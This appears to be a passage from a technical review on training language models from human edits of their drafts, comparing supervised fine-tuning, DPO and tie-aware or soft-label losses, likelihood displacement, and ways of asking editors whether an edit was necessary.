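Supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training did best, and was significantly better than supervised fine-tuning alone in both languages. IPO by itself was not significantly better than supervised fine-tuning on German and was far worse on Russian. The untrained model often translated its instructions into Russian and ignored the source text, and ranking two improbable translations doesn't teach a model to produce either. IPO also learned nothing from translations editors left unchanged, so it could use only 4,027 of the 9,290 Russian examples. Supervised fine-tuning could use all of them, including the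 unedited translations, which were probably the most likely to be acceptable.

Supervised fine-tuning on the post-edits also made the original translations more probable, although they weren't in the training data, because the two versions share so much text. On the Russian data, the originals' probability rose more than that of the post-edits. Berger and colleagues consider this a disadvantage because they regard the originals as erroneous. The increase is a disadvantage if the edit was necessary, but if the edit was neutral, the model has learned from one good answer without becoming less likely to produce the other.

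Preference training separated post-edits from originals more than supervised fine-tuning alone, though far from completely. On the German test set, the untrained model gave the post-edit a higher average probability per token than the original in 58% of pairs. This rose to 62% after supervised fine-tuning and to 70% after further training with IPO. The remaining 30% could include neutral edits as well as repairs that the model failed to learn, but the study didn't separate necessary edits from neutral ones, so the share of each is unknown. The study also had no human evaluation. A second automatic measure, MetricX, gave broadly similar results.

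### What theory predicts for each use of an edit

Misra and colleagues prove a theorem for each of the three uses of an edit record. Each theorem is about how close training can bring a model to the ideal one, which balances needing little editing against staying near the reference model.

How well supervised fine-tuning copes with ambiguous edits depends on how often users turn a draft into the best possible answer. The model learns to write what users produce after one round of editing, so if they only partly improve the drafts, it may fall short of the ideal however much data it gets. The bound on this shortfall shrinks if users are more likely to reach the best answer, or if the reference model was already close to the ideal.

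DPO has no permanent shortfall under the theorem's assumptions, even if users rarely reach the best answer. But the logged pairs must cover the possible answers well enough to compare different models, and users' edits must satisfy the balance equation, which links edits in one direction to edits in the other.

The third method trains a model to predict how much users will edit a draft, then trains the language model to reduce the predicted editing. The predictions are pessimistic for drafts unlike those in the log. This method also has no permanent shortfall, and its theorem doesn't need the balance equation. It works best when the amount of editing follows a simple pattern and the reference model already gives good answers fairly often. For all three methods, halving the remaining error takes about four times as many records.

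These guarantees help little when people make neutral edits out of habit. Such edits break the balance equation, so the DPO theorem no longer applies. The theorem about the amount of editing still applies, but only because it defines the ideal answer as the one people edit least. If a user habitually edits emails to say "Please send", a model that always writes "Please send" would be closer to that ideal, even though its emails would be no better.

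### Strong and weak simulated users

To test these predictions, Misra and colleagues had a language model, Qwen 3 32B, edit summaries and emails written by a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each type of document had its own list of preferences, such as "second person narrative" and "brief". A strong user edited a draft to satisfy the whole list, while a weak user edited it to satisfy only some of the preferences each time. Both had the same ideal answer, but the weak user's edits often stopped short of it.

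The researchers collected 20,000 records for summaries and 10,000 for emails from each kind of user. They tested every trained model on 200 new documents, always with the strong user. The table gives the average amount of editing, measured as Levenshtein distance divided by draft length, so lower is better.

| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
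|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, supervised fine-tuning beat DPO with the strong user's edits and lost with the weak user's, as the theory suggests. The second result is uncertain because the supervised score of 0.93 (lower is better) varied by about 0.19 between runs, more than its distance from DPO's 0.83. The two methods were also almost level, at 0.77 and 0.78, when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the test user. On emails, DPO did better with either user's edits, so the quality of the edits can't be the only factor.

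DPO also made summaries worse than no training when it learned from the strong user. This may be partly because models trained with DPO or the combined method tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off these repetitions before measuring the cost, but some of the damage may have remained.

Adding the supervised and DPO losses together gave the best summaries by a wide margin, but did little for emails when the edits came from the weak user. The last method in the table trains several models and chooses among them while people use the assistant. It mostly picks the model whose drafts have needed the least editing so far, but occasionally tries the others. This method never gave the best result, though it always came close.

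A developer who doesn't know how thoroughly users edit therefore has some reason to combine examples with rankings, or to test several models on live requests. But the experiment covers only incomplete edits, not unnecessary ones. Misra and colleagues leave a study with human users to future work.

### Why similar pairs can lower both probabilities

DPO can lower the edited answer's probability as long as it lowers the original's more. This can happen when an edit leaves most of the text unchanged, as many edits do.

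In the email, "Could you" and "Please" are both followed by "send the file by Friday". Training can make the question less probable by lowering the probability of those words after "Could you". But the model represents the two openings similarly, so this may also lower their probability after "Please".

Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, because the lost probability has to go to other answers. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

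A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model represents each word by a single number for how negative it is, with 1 for "No", 1.2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" changes each word's score in proportion to its own number times the difference between the two answers, which is $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$. "No" changes by −0.2, "Never" by −0.24 and "Yes" by +0.2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but both scores fall while the score for "Yes" rises. Real models represent words with long lists of numbers, but the same thing can happen when two answers share most of their meaning.

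For longer answers, Razin and colleagues developed a measure of similarity based on the model's internal representations, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = H' \cdot H - \lVert H' \rVert^2$$

Here $H'$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors at each position in the preferred answer, and $H$ is the same sum for the other answer. The dot is an inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. If $H' = (2,1)$ and $H = (2,2)$, the score $H' \cdot H - H' \cdot H'$ is $6 - 5 = 1$. If $H = (0,2)$ instead, the score is $2 - 5 = -3$. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability.

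The refusal experiment in the same paper resembles the case of neutral edits. Razin and colleagues had two language models answer unsafe requests and ranked refusals above other answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model broke the tie. DPO training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results. Ranking one acceptable answer above another therefore helped make unacceptable answers more common, though the pairs were separate answers from a model, not edits.

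Displacement is sometimes harmless. If "Please could you send the file by Friday?" gains the probability that the other two sentences lose, the user is no worse off. Berger and colleagues found that IPO alone lowered the probability of both versions of the German translations, yet quality scores rose. The risk is greater when few answers are right. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics and reasoning, where several studies found that DPO tends to reduce performance.

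### Which similar pairs cause trouble

Pairs with similar wording are easy to find in an edit log, but they aren't necessarily the harmful ones. Pal and colleagues (2024) suggested that a small edit distance, relative to length, was a cause of displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this by training on groups of 512 pairs with different degrees of similarity. Groups with higher CHES scores had larger falls in the preferred answer's probability. Edit distance was not a useful guide, and the preferred answer's probability rose in almost all of the groups selected by edit distance.

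Small changes can even make good training data. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that when two answers differ in many irrelevant ways, it is hard to learn what made one better. They had GPT-4 Turbo revise Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 prompts while changing as little as possible. Training on these revisions gave better results than training on three other sets of pairs, even though the revisions were closest to the originals.

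Revisions that changed "as little as possible" still had an average Levenshtein distance of 1,108 characters, much more than a change from "Could you send" to "Please send". A stronger model made them, following instructions to improve clarity, correctness and engagement. The result supports training on small changes that really improve the text, which would exclude most neutral edits.

Researchers have suggested several remedies for displacement. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs in the refusal data with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised loss to DPO did, although the supervised loss also kept them from falling. Keeping up to 15% of the data worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. A developer who applied the same filter to edits might have to discard most of them, possibly including necessary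 ones.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MixDPO, which trains with DPO on pairs whose quality ratings differ clearly, then with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the close pairs. For edits, this would mean ranking clear repairs above the originals and treating the edited answer in a doubtful case as one more good example.

In the main experiment with Llama-3-8B, MixDPO had a length-corrected win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat assistants, compared with 9.4% for DPO. But it did worse than DPO on another test, Arena-Hard, where its two reported win rates were 16.6% and 26.3%, compared with DPO's 20.4% and 31.2%. MixDPO was also sensitive to the definition of a close pair. Raising the threshold from a rating difference of 0.5 to 1 lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score to 6.5%, below DPO's.

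MixDPO needs a rating for each answer, which an edit log doesn't contain. The size of the edit is a poor substitute, because a necessary edit can be smaller than a neutral one.

Other methods change the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for variants that don't drive the probabilities of both the winner and the loser towards zero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' anchored preference optimisation (APO) lets the developer choose whether the winner's probability should rise or fall. That choice depends on whether the winner is better than what the model already writes, which Amazon's old post-edits often weren't. The log contains the ranking of winner and loser, but not how the winner compares with the model's current output.

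### Training rules that allow for doubt

None of these remedies gives the model a signal that two answers may be equally good. Other rules can, if the developer has extra information. In the table, $g$ is the reward gap between the edited answer and the original.

| Rule | Change to training | Information missing from an edit log |
|---|---|---|
| Tie model | gives ties their own probability | pairs that people called equal |
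| Discarding ties | leaves out pairs without a winner | which pairs those are |
| Margin | replaces $g$ with $g - m$ in the loss | how strongly people prefer the edited answer |
| Ranking by strength | gives stronger preferences larger gaps | which preferences are stronger |
| Soft label | replaces a certain win with a probability $t$ | how likely the edit was to be neutral |

Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) proposed the two standard ways to add ties to the Bradley–Terry model. In terms of the gap, Rao and Kupper's version is

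$$P(y' \succ y) = \sigma(g - \ln\theta), \qquad P(y \succ y') = \sigma(-g - \ln\theta)$$

with the remaining probability going to a tie. The parameter $\theta$ is at least 1, and a larger value makes ties more common. Davidson's version is

$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{e^{g/2}}{e^{g/2} + e^{-g/2} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{g/2} + e^{-g/2} + \nu}$$

where $\nu$, which can't be negative, plays the same role. With $\theta = 2$ and $\nu = 1$, the formulas give:

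| Model | Gap | Edited answer wins | Tie | Original wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Rao–Kupper | 2 | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| Davidson | 2 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

In both models, a tie is most likely when the gap between the two scores is 0. Training on a record labelled a tie therefore pulls the scores together, whereas the ordinary loss would push them apart.

Neither model helps with an unlabelled edit log, in which the edited answer always wins. Such a log records no ties, so the best-fitting values are $\theta = 1$ and $\nu = 0$, which reduce both models to Bradley–Terry. Counting untouched drafts as ties doesn't help either. Each of those ties compares a text with itself, so including them would make the model overestimate how often different texts tie.

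Many developers drop ties. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) compared responses to questions on criminal law. A language model judged whether each response gave an answer when it should, and whether it was correct, complete and supported by the sources. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 had a winner and the other two thirds were ties, which the researchers discarded. This avoids training on false preferences, but gives the reward model no direct evidence that the discarded answers were equally good. Developers can drop a tie only after both answers have been judged.

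### Margins and strength of preference

A margin makes the loss depend on how much better the winner is:

$$L = -\log \sigma(g - m)$$

With a margin of 1, the gap between the two answers' scores must be 1 larger to reach the same loss as with no margin. Meta set the margins for Llama 2 according to how strongly annotators preferred one answer.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, estimated the margins with a language model. They had Llama 3 70B compare each pair of answers 10 times. The margin was 0 if the judgements split 5 to 5, 0.8 if they split 9 to 1, and 1 if all 10 agreed.

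Applying this margin to edits would reduce the relative influence of neutral edits but not remove it. With a margin of 0, the loss is the ordinary one, which still pushes the scores of equally good answers apart. At a gap of 0, the push is 0.5 for a margin of 0 and 0.73 for a margin of 1, so a neutral edit would still have about two thirds of the effect of an undisputed improvement. The formula also ignores which answer the judgements favour. If 9 out of 10 favoured the original, the margin would still be 0.8, which would strengthen the push towards the edited answer. And 10 judgements from one language model may repeat the same bias, so a neutral edit could look like a unanimous preference.

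Padmakumar and colleagues tested the method on 150 pairs. Three annotators estimated how many people out of 10 would prefer each answer, and the researchers measured how well the reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Without margin | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt has several correct answers | 106 | 0.572 | 0.626 |
| Prompt has one correct answer | 44 | 0.802 | 0.799 |
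| Answers clearly differ | 124 | 0.640 | 0.686 |
| Answers are paraphrases | 26 | 0.631 | 0.652 |

The improvement for prompts with several correct answers is encouraging. For paraphrases, which are closest to neutral edits, it is only 0.021 on 26 pairs and could easily be chance. Correlations also fell on two of the six sources of test data. The ordinary reward model's average error was smaller on paraphrases than on other pairs, at about 18 percentage points against 24, although the paper's abstract presents paraphrases as a weak point.

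Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use information about strength without turning it into a number. They sort several comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and train the reward model to give them gaps in the same order. For $k$ comparisons with gaps $g_1$ to $g_k$, the probability of that order is

$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{g_j}}{1 + \sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{g_i}}$$

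With a single comparison, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. With two, suppose the stronger preference has a gap of 2 and the weaker one a gap of 0.5. The formula gives this ordering a probability of 0.46, but only 0.14 if the gaps are swapped, so training favours a larger gap for the stronger preference. The 1 in the denominator represents a gap of zero, which the gap for every recorded preference should exceed. Training therefore pushes even the weakest preference's gap away from zero, and would do the same for a neutral edit.

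Kaufmann and colleagues tested three measures of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each pair of answers. Agreement between annotators worked best, raising the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and matching that loss's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Annotators' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.414$). Response times did poorly, possibly because annotators also had to fill in other details about each comparison.

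Agreement is also the hardest of the three to get from an edit log, because usually only one person edits each draft. A product may record how long an edit took, but that includes reading and typing time, and rewriting a long passage takes longer than correcting a date, whether or not the rewrite matters more. Kaufmann and colleagues also discarded ties, though they suggest that future versions could use them as evidence of small differences.

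### Soft labels

A soft label treats the edited answer as a probable winner instead of a certain one. If $t$ is its chance of winning, the loss is

$$L = -t \log \sigma(g) - (1-t)\log \sigma(-g)$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(g) = t$.

Suppose 34% of edits are neutral, the upper limit from the Finnish translation study. If people would choose either answer half the time after a neutral edit, and always choose the edited answer otherwise, then

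$$t = 0.66 \times 1 + 0.34 \times 0.5 = 0.83, \qquad g = \ln\frac{0.83}{0.17} \approx 1.59$$

| Chance that the edit is neutral | Target $t$ | Best gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | no upper limit |
| 4% | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 34% | 0.83 | 1.59 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

The soft label stops the gap from growing without limit, even if the edited answer wins every time. But a single target for all edits is wrong for most of them. A gap of 1.59 is too large for every neutral edit and may be too small for an edit that corrects a dangerous mistake. With DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of that size multiplies the odds of one sentence against the other by nearly 8 million. Soft labels weaken the push on similar answers but don't change its direction, so likelihood displacement can still occur.

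Pang and colleagues mention two versions of DPO for noisy labels, which differ in an important way here. Conservative DPO (cDPO), from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, uses soft labels like these. Robust DPO, from Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), assumes that a known share of labels, $\varepsilon$, point the wrong way, and tries to recover what training on correct labels would have given:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(g) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-g)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

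With $\varepsilon = 0.17$, conservative DPO has its lowest loss at a gap of 1.59. Robust DPO's loss has no minimum if the edited answer always wins, because the second term keeps falling as the gap grows. Robust DPO relies on wrong labels appearing in both directions so that they offset each other. It also assumes that each pair has a correct winner, which isn't true when the edit is neutral.

Soft labels can at least vary between editors. If all the preferential changes by de Almeida's translators were neutral, the translator with a rate of 6% would have a target of 0.97 and a gap of about 3.5, while the one with a rate of 47% would have a target of about 0.77 and a gap of about 1.2. These are lower limits on the gaps, since some of those changes were probably improvements. To set the targets properly, a developer would need to know how often each editor replaces one good answer with another,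 which requires someone to compare the two answers.

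## What to ask people so that the ambiguity does not arise

The easiest time to collect the information that these training rules lack is while the person still has the draft open. When a user changes "Could you send the file by Friday?" to "Please send the file by Friday.", the product could ask whether the draft was usable as it stood, and whether the new sentence is better or just as good. If the edited answer is acceptable, the two replies separate the three kinds of edit:

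| Was the draft usable? | How does the new version compare? | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|
| No | Better | Necessary |
| Yes | Better | Improving |
| Yes | Equally good | Neutral |

A developer needs both replies, because a ranking alone gives little information about the quality of either answer. Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2024) point out this limit of rankings in *Let Me Teach You*, an opinion piece on what language models could gain from research on teaching.

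Inferring the replies afterwards works poorly, even with ordinary comparisons. *PLC-DPO* (2026) introduces a variant of DPO that estimates how likely each pair of answers is to be a tie. On the MultiPref dataset, its average estimate was 8.1% for pairs on which annotators were unanimous, 9.0% for pairs on which they were divided, and 10.0% for pairs that most of them had called ties. The order is right, but a developer could hardly pick out the ties from a difference of two percentage points. Training can apparently still allow for ties without identifying them reliably. When exact ties replaced 30% of the pairs in another dataset, the method scored 68.5, compared with 51.6 for a rival method.

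### Asking about the draft before the edit

Someone who has just rewritten a sentence may be inclined to say that it needed rewriting, so the question about the draft should come first. Some model evaluations already use a similar order. For *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, annotators scored each of two answers from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect) and could label common faults before choosing between the answers or calling a tie. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of systems that read Indian languages aloud, listeners gave an overall verdict before they saw six detailed questions, and couldn't change it afterwards. The researchers wanted to prevent listeners from rationalising their choice.

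A five-point score doesn't show which answers are acceptable unless the instructions set a threshold, for instance by defining 3 as "usable without changes". Asking whether a draft is usable can also affect the edit, because a user who has just said yes may leave the draft alone. That would prevent some neutral edits but also some improvements.

### "No change needed" and "equally good"

Annotators who are paid to edit need a way to finish the task without editing. Kreutzer and colleagues told students to mark or correct each translation and didn't mention leaving one alone, which may partly explain why the students corrected almost every sentence. The researchers had also removed translations that matched the reference exactly, including some of the best ones, but the same students often found nothing to mark in the ones that remained. Asking for minimal changes isn't enough, since the Finnish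 students had such instructions and 34% of their edits were still correct but unnecessary.

Similarly, some people evidently give an opinion in a survey only because they are asked for one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that answers shift dramatically when a survey includes an "I don't know" option.

Many people use a tie option when they have one. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that 30–40% of votes were draws in three datasets from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. In a sample of 3,000 votes, draws were about 37% more likely for requests that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy and 35% more likely for those it rated as highly objective. They hardly depended on how close the two models' overall ratings were. A draw is therefore better evidence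 about the request than about whether the models are equally good.

The same caution applies to "no change needed". An editor who leaves 60% of drafts unchanged may be less fussy than one who leaves 20% unchanged, or may receive easier requests. A developer who compares editors should give them similar drafts.

A plain tie also doesn't show whether both answers were good or bad. The listeners in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* could choose "Both Good" or "Both Bad". For edits, these options would distinguish a neutral edit from a failed repair.

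The main drawback of allowing ties is that people use them unevenly. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, individual annotators marked between 0% and 25.7% of pairs as ties, and those who marked more ties agreed less with the group. The paper suggests that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. The correlation doesn't show that the ties were wrong, though, because someone who honestly sees no difference would also agree less with a group that does. A developer could test whether annotators overuse ties by giving them some pairs in which one answer has a known fault.

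### Marking errors instead of correcting them

People can also mark the wrong words without rewriting anything. Kreutzer and colleagues gave each of their ten students 100 sentences to correct, 100 to mark, and 100 for which they could choose the method. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one. The estimated difference was 42 seconds per sentence in a statistical model that allowed for differences between students, talks and sentence lengths. Correcting took 0.6 clicks and keystrokes per character, compared with 0.03 for marking. The paper concludes that marking needs "several orders of magnitude" less effort, but the differences it measured were a factor of 5 in time and 20 in clicks and keystrokes.

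The researchers then trained the same translation model on about 1,000 sentences of each kind. In the table, higher is better for BLEU and METEOR, which measure similarity to a reference translation, and lower is better for TER.

| Training data | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| 1,035 corrected sentences | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| A fifth of the corrected sentences | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
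| 1,042 marked sentences | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Words marked at random | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |

Corrections had a significant advantage over markings only on METEOR. Three bilingual judges also compared 120 translations from each trained model with the original model's. They judged 65.2% of the non-identical translations at least as good after training on corrections, and 64% after training on markings. The share they judged better was 49.1% for corrections and 43.0% for markings.

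A fifth of the corrections took about as much effort as all the markings but improved TER and BLEU less. Markings were more efficient only once total annotation time exceeded about five and a half hours.

However, students were less consistent when marking than when correcting. When they judged the same sentences again, their agreement with themselves (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.52 for markings and 0.82 for corrections. They chose marking for 61.9% of the sentences where they had a choice, yet six of the ten said they generally preferred correcting.

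Asking the same person to mark the errors and then correct the sentence would probably help separate necessary edits from the rest. If the student who rewrote "Es war ein dicker Wald" had first marked only "dicker" as wrong, the change to "Es war" would stand out as unnecessary. Marking takes about a fifth as long as correcting, so doing both should add at most a fifth to the time, and perhaps less because the person reads the sentence only once. Kreutzer and colleagues didn't train a model on this combination, and the markings would miss necessary insertions and changes of word order.

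### Feedback from one person and an edit by another

A developer can also have some people judge an answer and others edit it. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large dataset that NVIDIA collected this way from more than 7,000 annotators. The dataset covers general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English, and is one of the few sources of human edits to chat answers that include a written judgement of the original.

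The first group of annotators wrote two to ten sentences about each answer, starting with a rating of not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. Three to five people judged each answer, and the researchers kept the three whose ratings agreed most. A second group edited the answers to address this feedback and summarised their changes.

The researchers didn't send editors the answers that most annotators called perfectly helpful, because they saw no way to improve them meaningfully. This filter should prevent many neutral edits. But they also left out answers that most annotators called not helpful, since those needed a complete rewrite. This excluded some of the clearest necessary edits. The remaining answers are in the middle of the scale, where necessary and improving edits are hardest to tell apart. A "mostly helpful" answer could be acceptable with room for improvement, or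 good except for one serious mistake.

In the early stages, many editors changed what they thought needed changing instead of following the feedback. When the researchers inspected samples of these disagreements, they found that the feedback writers were right much more often than the editors. The researchers suspect that editors overlooked faults that would have taken a long time to fix. Edits that ignored the feedback shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed it lengthened them by about 33.

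The researchers had editors redo these tasks and kept both versions as a training pair, marking the edit that followed the feedback as preferred. An ordinary edit log would have recorded the first edit as a correction. The researchers also used Llama 3.3 70B to compare each editor's summary with the feedback, and dropped any feedback the summary didn't address.

The final data contain feedback on 81,642 answers, edits to 14,461 answers, and pairs of good and bad edits for 3,274 answers. Wang and colleagues trained one model to write feedback and another to edit. Using both models raised the Arena-Hard score of Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 74.8, and that of a stronger NVIDIA model from 85.0 to 87.0. Generating many drafts and pieces of feedback for each prompt, and selecting the best result, raised the stronger model's score to 92.7. In a small test of a scaled-up version of the system, people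 judged its answer better than the original model's for 16 of 44 prompts, worse for 7 and about the same for 21.

To test whether the feedback mattered, the researchers trained another editing model on the same edits without the feedback. On Arena-Hard, this model scored 84.5, compared with 86.4 for the equivalent model with feedback and 85.0 for the unedited answers. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the model without feedback did better (67.4 against 64.4). The Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of about 1.5 points, so they are only weak evidence that feedback helps on harder tasks. These results don't show how many of the human edits were necessary.

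The editing model also learned to copy the original answer about 30% of the time, even when the feedback named clear faults. Further training with unchanged copies as the rejected answers stopped this completely. That made sense for answers with known faults, but it gave the model no examples of good answers that an editor should leave alone.

### Reasons and severity

Asking for a reason is more direct than inferring one from behaviour. A short menu could offer "wrong fact", "breaks a rule", "wrong tone" and "just my preference". But people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice.

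In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better answer from pairs of AI answers and explain each choice. In four trials per person, the page that asked for the explanation secretly displayed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants didn't notice the swap in 91% of these trials. One person chose an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus, then praised the "specific and accurate information" in the swapped answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The explanations participants gave after an unnoticed swap did not differ from genuine ones in length or timing, so a developer couldn't use those features to filter them out.

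People who edit a text should be harder to fool, because they wrote the new version themselves. The experiment also shows that people can invent reasons, but not how often they do so when nobody deceives them. Still, a user who writes "Please send" out of habit might well explain that it sounds clearer. *HelpSteer3* partly avoids this problem because annotators give their reasons before anyone has made an edit to defend.

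Asking people how serious a problem is, or how strongly they prefer an answer, can show which judgements to rely on. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chat answers after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. "Slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models. But people also use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and the share of their scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Two people may grade the same problem as "serious" and "minor", so a developer should compare each grade with others from the same person.

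### A blind second reader

A second reader who wrote neither answer can judge both. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, though it was designed to compare training methods. Annotators saw the prompt, a reference answer and two anonymous responses. They could choose either response, "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge", and were explicitly allowed not to force a preference. For edits, the reader should see the two versions in random order and also say whether each is acceptable.

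Hiding which version came from the editor keeps the reader from assuming that the revised text must be better, an assumption that may have influenced the Slovak judges. A typo or other sign of human typing can still reveal the edited version. The reader also needs the same context as the user, including rules such as the one about deadlines.

### What an audit of 200 edits can correct

A second reading of every edit would be expensive, but a developer can audit a random sample. Suppose blind readers examine 200 edits and find 68 of them, or 34%, unnecessary. The 95% margin of error is

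$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.34 \times 0.66}{200}} \approx 0.066$$

or about 6.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 27% and 41%. Halving the margin would take 800 edits. The formula assumes independent edits. If only a few editors made all 200, the real uncertainty about other editors is larger.

The audit gives the developer an overall rate to use in training. In a log of 10,000 edits, about 3,400 would be unnecessary. If the readers also found that 40 of the 68 unnecessary edits were improvements and 28 were neutral, the neutral rate would be 14%, with a margin of about 4.8 points. The soft label from the previous section would then have a target of $0.86 + 0.07 = 0.93$ and a best gap of about 2.6. That section's example treated all 34% as neutral, so its gap of 1.6 would be too cautious here.

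The developer can also correct for readers' mistakes if their error rates are known. If readers misjudge 10% of necessary edits and 10% of unnecessary ones, a true rate $p$ produces an observed rate of $0.1 + 0.8p$. An observed 34% then means a true rate of 30%. A larger sample wouldn't remove this bias, but including some edits of known type would help measure it.

The developer can't use the audit to label the edits that nobody checked. If the developer called a random 34% of them unnecessary, $2 \times 0.34 \times 0.66$, or about 45%, of the labels would be wrong, compared with only 34% if the developer called every edit necessary.

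A single error rate also hides where the errors are. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement, so errors in preference data depend on the item. In another of Wu's experiments, reversing 30% of the labels did much more damage when they belonged to the closest pairs than when they belonged to the clearest. The smaller of the two reward models he tested had a preference flip rate of 40% in the first case and 23% in the second. These figures don't carry over directly to neutral edits, which have no correct order to reverse, but they show that the same overall error rate can have very different effects depending on which pairs contain the errors.

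Breaking the audit down by editor or type of change would help, but it needs more data. With 20 edits from each of ten editors, the margin of error for an editor at 34% is about 21 points. The usual accuracy test can't replace an audit, since Wu found that reversing a random 10% of labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points.

### Time and disagreement

Questions take time, and users want to send the email rather than help train a model. A product could show the question after a random one in 50 edits, which would give 200 replies from 10,000 edits if everyone answered. Many wouldn't answer, and those who did might be the ones most annoyed by the draft, in which case the sample would overstate how many edits were necessary. Paid annotators can't skip the question so easily, but they usually know less than the user about what the text is for.

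A deeper objection is that people disagree about what is acceptable. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They recommend repeating questions in later sessions, rewording them and changing the order of the answers to see which judgements are stable. In one of their analyses, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But these checks wouldn't catch an annotator who consistently answers a different question from the one the developer meant to ask.

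Some disagreement disappears when people know the situation. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee and asks what to order at a market. Recommending a hand-poured coffee is right if the user has enough credit on their wristband, but not if the credit covers only coffee from the self-service urn. For 200 such pairs of situations, two annotators agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the user's preference should guide the answer. The researchers designed the situations to make the difference clear, so agreement on ordinary requests would probably be lower.

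A specific question should therefore work better than a general one. "Does this draft break a rule you have to follow?" has a clearer answer than "Is this draft acceptable?", though it would miss a draft that gives the wrong date. When people disagree about taste, the developer can keep each person's reply separate, as Xu and colleagues recommend for annotators' judgements.
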